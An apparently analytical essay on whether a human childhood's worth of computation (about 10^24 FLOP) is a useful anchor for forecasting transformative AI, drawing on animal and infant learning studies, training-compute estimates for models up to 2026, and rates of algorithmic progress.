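The chicks hatched in darkness and lived alone in chambers with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object they saw was a computer-generated shape that rotated through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to what they see early in life, so in the second week the experimenter showed this shape from a new angle on one screen and an unfamiliar shape on the other. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar shape. The chicks succeeded from all 11 new viewpoints, even though changing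 the angle could alter the image more than changing the shape.

Pandey and colleagues built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and moved a virtual camera around inside it. They collected 80,000 small images for each version of the experiment at ten per second, or a little over two hours of footage. The transformers went through these images 100 times without labels, learning by making their responses to images within the same 300 milliseconds more alike.

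The researchers then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its output to distinguish the two shapes. When the classifier learned from labelled examples in 11 viewpoint ranges and was tested on the twelfth, the networks did as well as the chicks or better. They still did well when the classifier had examples from only one range. Networks that had seen more images performed better, and large networks didn't need more images than small ones.

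Two hours of footage is less than a chick sees in a week, but the transformers trained on it repeatedly and processed 8 million images, counting repeats. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a visual system learns from ten images a second, so a newborn that sleeps half the time would learn from about 430,000 images a day, or 3 million a week. By this rough count, the transformers and the chicks had similar amounts of visual experience, and the usual claim that transformers need vastly more data than animals doesn't hold for this task.

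The comparison is less even because the classifier was trained on thousands of labelled images of both shapes, while the chick gets no labels. In a control without labels, a network still scored above chance. The chick also needs an innate tendency to stand near the familiar object, which the experiment assumed and the machine didn't need.

Pandey and colleagues conclude that a generic learner with no built-in knowledge of objects or space is enough for this kind of recognition. But the researchers supplied a very useful expectation about the world through the training rule, which assumes that images close together in time probably show the same thing. A convolutional network, which has built-in spatial structure, beat the main transformer by 7 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that object recognition doesn't require detailed innate knowledge, but it suggests that a few general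 priors help.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* includes the chick study, SAYCam and BabyLM among its examples of networks learning efficiently. These examples make it puzzling that large models need so much data. One possible explanation is active learning, in which the learner chooses its own examples. Pandey and colleagues mention its absence as a limitation of their study, because their networks received images passively while chicks decide where to go and what to look at. Branwen doubts that active learning explains much, arguing that children often choose badly and will happily watch the same video hundreds of times.

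### Taking away what adults know

An adult can usually work out a new video game within minutes, while a program that learns by trial and error may need millions of moves. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested how much of this difference comes from what people know before they start.

The researchers designed a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, collects a key and reaches a door. Players received no instructions. The researchers then changed how things looked but kept the game's structure and shortest solution the same. They recruited 120 new players online for each version.

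| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects have misleading appearances | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space resembles platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| As above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All these visual cues removed | 20 | 40 |

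Removing all the cues made people about 11 times slower. Knowing that keys open doors helped, but more general expectations helped more. Players did especially badly when they couldn't tell which parts of the screen were objects, or couldn't assume that things that look alike behave alike.

For comparison, Dubey and colleagues had a learning program play a simpler version of the game, since the full one was too hard for it. Most of the changes made no significant difference to the program's performance. But it needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network had that assumption built in.

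But prior knowledge doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. In an earlier test with a small game, people made about 3,000 moves in just under a minute, while the program needed about 4 million to solve the same game. At that rate, the 20 minutes people spent on the hard game without visual cues is around 60,000 moves, still far fewer than the program used on the easy one. These people still had the advantage of knowing that things fall, that the left arrow key moves a character left, and that a game has a goal. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game themselves, though they had played earlier versions hundreds of times.

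Many people gave up on the version that took 20 minutes on average, so the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep players from quitting. If those who gave up were the slower players, the 20-minute average understates the true slowdown.

The players were adults who had already learned about ladders, keys and arrow buttons, so the effect does not measure what evolution supplied. Dubey and colleagues compared the slowdown from removing each expectation with the age at which babies first show it, and found that removing earlier expectations slowed players more. A basic idea of objects appears by two months, grouping by similarity at three to five months, and quick recognition of particular objects at 18 to 24 months. Some of the earliest expectations may be innate, but two months is long enough to learn from experience. By the estimate that Pandey and colleagues use, a baby who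 is awake half the time would process 26 million images by that age.

The lifetime anchor includes the computation behind an expectation only if people learn that expectation during childhood. An experiment on adults can't show whether they did, so researchers would have to compare newborns or very young animals that had different early experiences.

### Matching the computation as well

Almost all these experiments try to match the learner's experience, but none of them matches its computation. For BabyLM the difference is easy to estimate. The version of GPT-BERT that served as the baseline for the Strict track in 2025 had about 120 million parameters and trained for 12,330 steps on 131,072 tokens each:

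6 × (1.2 × 10^8) × 12,330 × 131,072 ≈ 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP

A child who hears a million words a month takes 100 months, or about 2.6 × 10^8 seconds, to hear 100 million. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the child's brain performs 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, over 200,000 times as much as GPT-BERT. Even at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the brain performs 2,000 times as much. Choshen and colleagues chose not to limit computation partly because, by some estimates, BabyLM entries are unlikely to use more than a child has available, and these figures would support a much stronger claim.

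The gap is probably smaller for the chicks. A chicken has roughly 200 million neurons, so its brain performs about 10^18 FLOP in a week if each neuron accounts for 10^4 FLOP/s, as the usual estimate for the human brain implies. If a vision transformer had 10 million parameters, it would need about 3 × 10^16 FLOP to process 8 million images of 64 patches each. The machine did as well as the chick with perhaps a fortieth of the computation, although the chick was also learning to walk, peck and find food.

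Where the machines succeed, they use little computation, and their successes are evidence against the need for detailed innate knowledge of objects or of what nouns refer to. But the successes all involve narrow abilities, and most depend on some general prior that the researchers built in or that the child's behaviour added to the data. The failures are much harder to interpret, because a BabyLM model that can't form questions or follow instructions lacks a child's senses as well as a child's innate priors, and it uses a tiny fraction of a child's computation.

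To separate these explanations, someone could keep BabyLM's data limits but use as much computation as a child does. With GPT-BERT's 1.6 billion tokens of exposure, 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough to train a network of about 27 trillion parameters, some 200,000 times larger than GPT-BERT. Trained with ordinary methods, such a network would probably memorise the corpus, and nobody knows whether the strong weight decay that Kim and colleagues used would prevent this at that size. If the network learned what an eight-year-old knows about language, there would be less reason to add evolution's computation to the benchmark. If it failed, that alone would not show that it needed innate priors, because it might instead have lacked sensory experience or a better learning algorithm.

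## Whether children learn in the way machines are trained

A network that failed to match a child, even with the same data and computation, might be learning less efficiently. Children choose what to look at, try things out, copy their parents and keep learning throughout their lives, whereas a language model in pretraining processes text that somebody else has selected. A forecaster who uses 10^24 FLOP as a benchmark needs to know which of these differences change the amount of computation a machine requires.

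### What brains and networks have in common

Brains and neural networks both store what they learn in a very large number of connections, which experience adjusts. Brains and networks also develop some of the same features. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles. Networks that learn to label photographs develop similar edge detectors in their first layers, although nobody programs them to. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better it predicted how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex would respond to the same pictures.

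This is good evidence that the two systems solve some problems in similar ways, but weak evidence that they need similar amounts of computation. Edges are useful for describing almost any photograph, so quite different learning methods find them.

Children probably don't learn by the method used to train machines. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to adjust the network's connections. Many neuroscientists doubt that a brain can do exactly this, because a synapse receives only local signals. According to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the learning rules that researchers have proposed for the brain since 1949 perform no better than backpropagation, and often worse. If the brain uses a rule like these, machines may already have the better method of adjusting connections, and something else must explain why children need so little data.

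### Choosing what to learn

Active learning can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Suppose a chemist wants to find a melting point to within a millionth of the possible range, and each experiment shows only whether the substance melts at one temperature. If the chemist picks temperatures at random, this takes around a million experiments. Always testing the middle of the remaining range takes only 20, because each test halves the range and 2^20 is about a million.

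Branwen accepts that savings like this could in theory explain the whole gap between children and models, but doubts that children choose well enough. As a child, Branwen spent weeks making the hero of a Mario game jump into the first pit because the sound of his death was funny.

More careful observation suggests that children often choose sensibly. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), children guessed where three cartoon characters would reappear from behind a hedge. They could switch characters whenever they liked and got no reward for correct guesses. They tended to switch to characters they had played with less, and to those whose hiding places they could expect to get better at predicting. But as a group they did not improve significantly at the game, which lasted about four minutes on average.

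Even behaviour that looks repetitive can produce good data. *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* describes networks that learned from whatever was at the centre of a toddler's view during 12 minutes of play. They learned to recognise objects from different angles significantly better than networks trained on what adults had looked at. Toddlers look for a long time at a toy they are holding and often turn it as they look, so staring at one toy gives them many views.

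Research on word learning gives Branwen more support. Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants’ Novel Word Learning*, showed unfamiliar objects to 75 infants aged 20 to 23 months. One group could hear an object's name by looking at it for 0.7 seconds. Another heard names in random order, and a third heard them in the order an infant in the first group had chosen. All three groups learned some names, and choosing gave no advantage. In an early version of the experiment, infants often kept picking the same object, so the researchers blocked immediate repeats. The infants may not have realised they were in control, and the study was too small to detect a modest benefit. But *Word learning from a tablet app* reports that toddlers did better when they couldn't choose.

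The benefit of choosing one's own tests is clearer in adults. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave adults four objects and a machine that switched on when the right ones were on it. When the machine needed a combination of objects, 69 per cent of those who ran their own tests identified the right ones, compared with 45 per cent of those who watched the same tests. There were 32 possible explanations, so five perfectly informative tests would have been enough, but successful adults used about 11. Language models did not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests, although GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule more often than the average adult.

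None of these effects is nearly large enough to explain why models use thousands of times as much data as people, so Branwen is probably right that choice isn't the main reason. The experiments lasted only minutes, though, and small advantages could build up over a childhood.

Selecting a machine's training data changes how much computation it needs, and researchers have measured this effect directly. In *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (2024), Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues trained networks on batches of pictures and text that an algorithm had selected as especially useful. These networks surpassed the best existing models with up to ten times less computation. The algorithm used another network, trained on a small and carefully chosen dataset, to identify useful examples. *Bad Students Make Great Teachers* (2023) reports that selecting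 data can reduce total computation, even counting what the selection itself uses. If a tenfold reduction carried over to other kinds of training, it would account for one of the three orders of magnitude in Cotra's allowance for inferior algorithms.

### Learning with a body

Babies also learn by moving. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* argues that crawling and walking shape how children think and talk about space, since a baby who can get around has to notice where things are. Branwen sees no sign that having a body gives machines a general benefit, and points out that language models have helped robots more than robot data has helped other models.

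People with severe muscle weakness provide another test. Spinal muscular atrophy weakens the muscles, often from infancy, and children with type 2 learn to sit but never to walk. *Executive function is inversely correlated with physical function* reports that, among adults with the disease, those with less physical ability did better on tests of executive function, which includes planning and self-control. Type 1 starts in the first six months of life. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1*, however, describes two children who had serious cognitive impairment, could hardly move and did not speak. It is hard to tell whether lack of movement, lack of conversation or the disease itself harmed their development.

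Like the evidence from blind and deaf people, this suggests that a child can manage without a great deal of ordinary experience. It doesn't show that a child could learn without affecting the world at all, because someone who can't walk can still ask for a toy and see what happens.

If a machine needs to act in a physical world, the developer has to provide one. A simulator that runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, about as fast as a good gaming graphics card, would use 10^22 FLOP over a billion seconds, adding only 1 per cent to the lifetime anchor. If no simulation using that much computation is realistic enough, the developer may need real robots, which add a lot of time and expense but not necessarily much computation.

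### Sutton's argument against imitation

Richard Sutton thinks nearly all learning is based on acting and observing the consequences. In a 2025 interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*), he said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them which movements to make, and learn from what happens next. A language model learns what people said in various situations. Sutton doesn't think this amounts to a model of the world, because it predicts people's words and not the effects of an action. He also thinks this training gives the model no goal, and so no standard for judging one answer better than another.

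Sutton argued that animals never learn from examples of correct behaviour, and pointed out that squirrels don't go to school. He thinks that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. When Patel replied that children imitate people, Sutton asked about the first six months of life.

The evidence that newborns imitate adults is disputed. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019), in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, reported that newborns copied adults who stuck out their tongues or held up fingers, but a 2016 study of 106 infants had found no such copying. According to *Reliability of Listener Judgments of Infant Vocal Imitation*, researchers agree that the ability to imitate is a foundation for learning language, but infants rarely copy their caregivers' sounds in any obvious way.

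Sutton's position is much harder to defend for older children. Between 18 months and three years, children start to copy even useless actions, which psychologists call over-imitation. In a typical experiment, an adult performs several steps to get a reward out of a transparent box, and the child can see that some of the steps do nothing. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* cites studies that found the behaviour in different cultures but not in other primates, which skip the useless steps. *Social Learning in the Real-World* describes a version at a zoo, where visitors watched a stranger open such a box once and walk away. Most of the children and adults copied the useless steps, although nobody had taught them or told them they were in an experiment.

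Copying is sensible when the reason for a step is hard to see. Patel gave Sutton the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of hunting a seal in the Arctic and making it safe to eat, which involves many steps that no individual could work out alone. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps, with five options at each, and the learner finds out only at the end whether it worked. There are 5^20, or about 10^14, possible sequences, but a single demonstration can replace the search. Real tasks usually give some clues along the way, so the saving would be smaller, but it could still be very large.

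Sutton accepted Henrich's account but called this kind of learning a small thing on top of trial and error. That may be true of human learning as a whole, but much of what forecasters want from transformative AI, such as science and engineering, is learned in this way.

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argued that imitation and trial and error are not completely different. He compared predicting the next token to a very short trial, with a reward for getting close to the right answer. He also discussed two DeepMind programs that play Go: AlphaGo, which began by learning from human games, and AlphaZero, which learned entirely by playing itself and became stronger. Imitation turned out to be unnecessary in Go, but few other skills let a program easily make millions of attempts and always find out whether it succeeded.

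In the interview, Sutton shows that pretraining is unlike infancy, but not that it takes more computation, and imitation is one of the best ways to save computation.

### Teachers

Parents provide examples to copy, and the way they play with a child can also affect how much the child learns from those examples. In *Mimicry Enhances Observational Learning in 16-Month-Old Infants* (Somogyi and Esseily, 2014), an adult showed infants how to pull in a toy with a rake. Infants who had been playing alone learned nothing from the demonstration. Those who had played with the adult did better, and those the adult had mimicked during play did best. If the effect comes from making infants more attentive or more willing to learn, it has little bearing on computation, because a neural network processes its training data without needing to be motivated.

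Teachers also choose material and correct mistakes, and the lifetime anchor leaves out the computation their brains do. Counting it would make little difference. Two hours of an adult's undivided attention every day for 18 years is 4.7 × 10^7 seconds, or 4.7 × 10^22 FLOP at the usual rate of 10^15 FLOP per second. This adds about 5 per cent to the anchor's 10^24 FLOP. The total becomes much larger only if it also includes what the teacher, and the teacher's own teachers, had to learn first.

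### Knowledge from earlier generations

Followed back far enough, this reasoning leads to the whole of human culture. Most children understand counting by about the age of four, using number words that took people thousands of years to develop. Demographers estimate that roughly 100 billion people have ever been born. If each had lived for a billion seconds, which is too generous for most of history, their brains would have performed:

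10^11 people × 10^24 FLOP = 10^35 FLOP

This equals the compute of 100 billion childhoods, but is still a million times less than the evolution anchor. Only a tiny part of it went into discovering anything, but without those discoveries no child would reach the abilities of a modern adult in 10^24 FLOP.

A forecast of training compute shouldn't include those 10^35 FLOP, because that computation has already been done and developers can use much of what it produced for almost nothing. Counting it for the machine but not the child would make the comparison meaningless. Children and machines both inherit knowledge from earlier generations, so the fairest comparison leaves that computation out of both totals.

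Children and language models inherit different knowledge from other people. A language model is trained on far more of the written record than any person could read, but that record leaves out much of what people know. A child can learn some of it by watching someone tie a knot or calm an angry customer. AI companies are partly filling this gap by paying experts for examples and exercises.

Culture also creates a problem for combining Sutton's approach with the lifetime anchor. A machine that learned only by acting in a world without people would have to rediscover what children learn from others. The deaf adults in Nicaragua had not worked out exact counting on their own, even after decades of experience. The 10^24 FLOP benchmark is therefore reasonable for a machine that learns from experience only if the machine has access to people or their writing.

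### Stages, sensitive periods and forgotten years

A growing child gets different data at different ages. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* reports that the view from a baby's head is often cluttered at eight to ten months. After the first birthday, a single object also fills much of the view for long stretches. Around age two, children start to learn object names very quickly, often from a single example. Perhaps growth itself provides a useful order of lessons. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) calls attempts to imitate this with text largely unsuccessful, but those attempts were only a partial test because they did not change the learner's body or what it could do.

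Sensitive periods are times when experience has an unusually large or lasting effect. A kitten that has one eye covered during its first few months may never see properly with that eye, although the eye itself is healthy. Neural networks can have similar periods. In 2019, Alessandro Achille and colleagues reported that training a network on blurred pictures for too long at the start permanently reduced its accuracy, even when it later trained on sharp ones. The same blur did much less harm later in training. Bad early data can therefore waste the computation that follows, but sensitive periods don't prove that machines learn in a fundamentally different way from children.

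Branwen finds it strange that childhood takes so long. Larger networks usually learn more from each example, so a network as large as the brain should learn quickly, yet intelligent animals tend to have long childhoods. Branwen guesses that the brain's way of learning needs many steps in sequence. If children instead spend some of those years waiting for their bodies to mature, the lifetime anchor includes operations that a machine could skip.

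Experience that people later forget still belongs in the total, because it can have lasting effects. Childhood amnesia leaves most adults with almost no memories from before the age of about three, whereas GPT-3 could memorise whole pages after training on them once. But people keep the language and motor skills they learned in those years, and some forgotten events still leave traces, such as faster recognition of a blurred picture. Training likewise changes a network's parameters even when the network can't reproduce the example. Leaving out the first three years would in any case reduce a 32-year total by only 9 per cent.

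### Learning after training ends

Developers usually train a language model and then run it with its parameters fixed. Patel points out that most of a model's computation goes into running it, and that the model learns nothing from being run. People have no separate training phase, so the end of childhood is a fairly arbitrary point to stop counting their computation.

This difference can affect the computation needed for training. Suppose there are 1,000 occupations, and learning each takes a capable adult two years. Two years of brain activity is 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A person learns one occupation, but a model that can't learn on the job may have to learn all 1,000 in advance. At the same rate, that would take 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 63 childhoods. The occupations overlap, so the real figure would be lower. The model could also do far more than one person, and the developer would have to train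 it only once.

A machine that learned continuously could start with less training and pick up the rest as needed. If developers could also merge what different copies had learned, as Byrnes hoped, each copy could benefit from the others' work. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* raises the possibility that continual learning may not require a new kind of model, since it could be a property of a whole system, which might, for instance, keep notes and look them up. Patel imagines a model that can decide to train itself on what it has just seen. Researchers have told him that the simplest version, training on everything the model observes, doesn't work well.

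Recent models already learn partly by trial and error. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. This answers part of Sutton's objection, because the model tries something and changes according to the result. Sutton replied that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is quite different from learning how the physical world behaves. People also choose the tasks and decide what counts as success. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) draws a related contrast with children. In reinforcement learning, a model explores to get more reward later, whereas a child learning about causes may want to know how something works for its own sake.

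Reinforcement learning is also an expensive way to get information. Patel notes that a model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it learns whether it has succeeded. Take a model with 10^11 parameters and an attempt of 30,000 tokens. Writing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes about six more:

8 × 10^11 × 30,000 = 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP

A verdict of success or failure provides at most one bit. With 10^24 FLOP, the model could make about 40 million attempts and receive at most 40 million bits, or five megabytes. Pretraining the same model takes only 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and every token provides some information. One bit about whether a long plan worked may be much more useful than one bit about the next word, but the model needs pretraining first so that some of its attempts succeed.

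Children learn throughout an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. A toddler who fails to reach a biscuit still sees the chair move, hears it scrape and finds out how high the table is. Reinforcement learning makes training more like childhood, because the model acts and gets feedback on the results. But as long as that feedback is little more than a pass or a fail, the model gets much less from each attempt than a child would.

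## What training runs since 2020 say about the benchmark

Developers have now trained models using hundreds of times as much computation as a childhood. Forecasters can check the benchmark against what those training runs produced, no matter how differently children and models learn.

### Training runs measured in childhoods

The table divides each model's training compute by 10^24 FLOP. Most estimates come from Epoch AI. The totals for GPT-3, Chinchilla and DeepSeek-V3 use the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, counting only the parameters the model uses for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek makes DeepSeek-V3, Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok.

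| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Childhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.6 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

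Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. When a developer publishes the size of a model and its dataset, training compute is simple to calculate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had only Anthropic's hint that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which could mean anything from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

Even so, the largest runs use more compute than a childhood does even at the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed, which puts a 32-year childhood at 10^26 FLOP. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass that level, and Epoch projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Only a much higher estimate of the brain's speed, such as the one based on imitating single neurons, would mean that a childhood takes more compute than these runs.

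No well-documented estimate exists for the leading closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Informal guesses based on data-centre capacity run to a little over 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five of the largest developers use, but a company's total capacity isn't enough to work out how much went into one model. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that trend would put a run a year after Grok 4 at 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, but this is risky because individual developers have departed from the trend.

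More compute hasn't reliably produced a better model. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its competitors had. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining to continue the pattern. Transformer reports that OpenAI instead used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

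The table also leaves out experiments, so its totals understate the compute used to develop each model. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of spending on research and development compute at all three companies it examined.

### Converting later runs into 2020 terms

Cotra's median of 10^27 FLOP for the lifetime hypothesis assumed the algorithms of 2020. Comparing a later run with it means multiplying the run's compute by the improvement in algorithms since then. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, Grok 4's run in 2025 is equivalent to:

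(5 × 10^26) × 3^5 = 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms

Some adjustment is necessary. In 2024, Microsoft trained Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, on about 10 trillion tokens. The training took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than three times GPT-3's total. Phi-4 scored 85 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 44 per cent for GPT-3.

The size of the adjustment is much harder to establish. Cotra relied mainly on work by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image classifiers designed between 2012 and 2019, stopping each one when it matched the performance of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, and across the six the computation required halved about every 16 months. The same researchers found that the running time of software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved on fixed hardware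 about every 13 months for 21 years. Christiano told Cotra that an earlier survey by Grace was consistent with halving times between 13 and 36 months.

Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, with the lifetime requirement halving only every three and a half years. Researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but they can't measure progress towards a transformative model because nobody has built one. It might also need advances in several partly separate areas, such as vision, language and control of movement.

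Later work on language models suggests faster progress. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated from models published between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. These rates give very different equivalents for Grok 4:

| Source of the rate | Improvement per year | Grok 4 in 2020 terms (FLOP) |
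|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption for the lifetime anchor | 1.2 times | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Slow end of Christiano's range | 1.3 times | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Image classifiers | 1.7 times | 6.7 × 10^27 |
| Optimisation software | 1.9 times | 1.2 × 10^28 |
| Ho and colleagues, language models | 2.8 times | 9 × 10^28 |
| Threefold progress | 3 times | 1.2 × 10^29 |

The rates differ partly because the tasks differ in difficulty. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites later research in which the apparent speed of progress varied by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet is easy by current standards, so researchers have already found most of the ways to do it with little compute.

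How much an innovation helps can also depend on the amount of computation. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested many of the innovations behind the language-model estimate in small experiments and could account for only a small part of the improvement. Most of it came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, whose advantage grows with the size of the run. Developers had already made that switch by 2020 (GPT-3 was a transformer), so a rate measured from 2012 may overstate later progress. The threefold rate that Alexander uses, however, comes from an analysis that included data from 2020 to 2025.

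A conversion factor of 243 also implies a training run that nobody could have carried out. With GPT-3's proportions of parameters to tokens, a run of 10^29 FLOP would train a network with about 10^14 parameters, roughly a low estimate of the number of synapses in the brain, on 170 trillion tokens. Nobody knows whether the network would have resembled Grok 4, or whether anyone could have kept the training stable. If xAI's algorithms were behind the best of 2025, a factor based on the best ones is too high for Grok 4.

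At every rate in the table, including Cotra's own, Grok 4's training compute exceeds 10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms. The results range from a third above her median to more than a hundred times her median.

### The error in the original forecast

In his retrospective, Alexander attributes most of the error in Cotra's forecast to underestimating algorithmic progress. He uses a 2025 review by John Crox, who checked an updated version of her model against figures from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective compute, meaning the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Crox found that it grew 10.7-fold, because each year developers had 3.6 times as much computation and their algorithms became three times as efficient. Cotra had assumed that efficiency would grow closer to 1.3-fold a year.

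About three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from algorithms. Most of the rest comes from longer training runs, which Cotra had not modelled, and from small errors in spending and prices. She had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the other three main parts of her model. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, had noticed that this part of the forecast rested mainly on one paper about image classifiers, but mentioned it almost as an aside.

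An error in the annual growth rate compounds. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to transformative AI in Cotra's model at about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years to cover at 3.6 times a year but 12 years at 10.7 times a year. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into the updated model, its estimate for human-level AI moved to 2030.

The lifetime hypothesis requires a much smaller increase in compute, so the faster growth makes it easier to test. Going from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP to 10^28, Epoch AI's median for this hypothesis, is an increase of four and a half orders of magnitude. Developers would have reached 10^28 FLOP in late 2024 if compute grew 10.7 times a year, and would reach it in 2028 at the growth rate Cotra assumed. A forecaster who believed in the lifetime anchor and knew the true growth rate should therefore have given transformative AI about an even chance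 of being possible by 2025.

### What models can do in late 2026

Current models can do a lot of ordinary office work. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, analyse scientific data, build a website and check that its features work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. These are the developer's own results, and Astra's score is still more than a quarter below the maximum.

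Models have also become better at long tasks. METR, a research organisation, times skilled people on tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. When Alexander wrote in 2026, that length was close to a full day for the best models, a large increase since 2020. But most employers would require a success rate far above one half.

Giving a model a worker's job is a more direct test of whether it can replace the worker. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 trial of six models on tasks from the institute's own work. They included GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, the two highest scorers on an index Epoch compiles from many benchmarks. None of the six met the standard the institute expects of an employee. One institute can't represent the whole economy, but its work is mostly research, data analysis and writing, which should suit a language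 model better than most jobs.

On this evidence, no model has yet met Cotra's definition of transformative AI. The definition concerns what would happen if people ran many copies of a model, so current economic statistics aren't enough to settle the question. Companies might take years to reorganise around a model that was already good enough. But if copies of the best models can't yet do a researcher's job to an acceptable standard, running more of them is unlikely to have an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution. The world economy is still growing at roughly 3 per cent a year, a tenth of the rate Cotra used to illustrate a transformation.

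### What the results rule out

The unadjusted benchmark of 10^24 FLOP now looks wrong for the methods developers have. They passed it in 2022, and training with 500 times as much compute did not produce a model that could do what an educated adult can.

Grok 4 learned far more than one adult knows, including dozens of languages and some of every academic subject, but that breadth doesn't explain why it used 500 times the computation of a childhood. Even learning 1,000 occupations at a person's rate would take only 63 childhoods of computation. Grok 4 used eight times that and couldn't take over those occupations.

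The version with a thousandfold allowance has also become less likely, but it has not been ruled out, because Cotra gave the allowance a spread of about five orders of magnitude. Even if Grok 4's run was equivalent to 10^29 FLOP, it was only one order of magnitude above the median of 10^28. If the distribution were symmetrical, the failure to produce a transformative model at that point would rule out nearly 60 per cent of it and reduce Cotra's 5 per cent weight for the hypothesis to about 2 per cent. The true reduction should be smaller, because this calculation assumes that xAI would have built a transformative model if it had used enough computation, when a better algorithm or better data might have succeeded with the same amount.

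The results are consistent with treating a childhood's worth of computation as a lower bound. If human-level AI needs at least 10^24 FLOP, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP can still fall short of human level. A system that broadly matched people after training with less than a childhood's worth of computation would refute the lower bound.

### Models trained with less than a childhood

Nobody has done that, but some models below 10^24 FLOP are surprisingly capable. One of them, Phi-4, scored 56 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions in Microsoft's tests, against 51 per cent for OpenAI's much more expensive GPT-4o. Another is Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that Alibaba trained in 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens, or 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Alibaba claimed that it could rival a 72-billion-parameter model from the year before, which had taken about nine times as much computation.

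The results from these models do not come close to refuting the floor. On a test of factual questions with short answers, Phi-4 answered 3 per cent correctly and GPT-4o answered 39 per cent. Phi-4's 14 billion parameters may be too few to store that many facts. It was also considerably worse than GPT-4o at following detailed instructions.

Both models also learned from larger ones through distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger model's output. GPT-4o wrote much of Phi-4's training material, and Alibaba used its larger Qwen3 models to train the small one. A larger model can explain a solution step by step and leave out the repetition and errors of ordinary web pages, so the small model learns more from each token.

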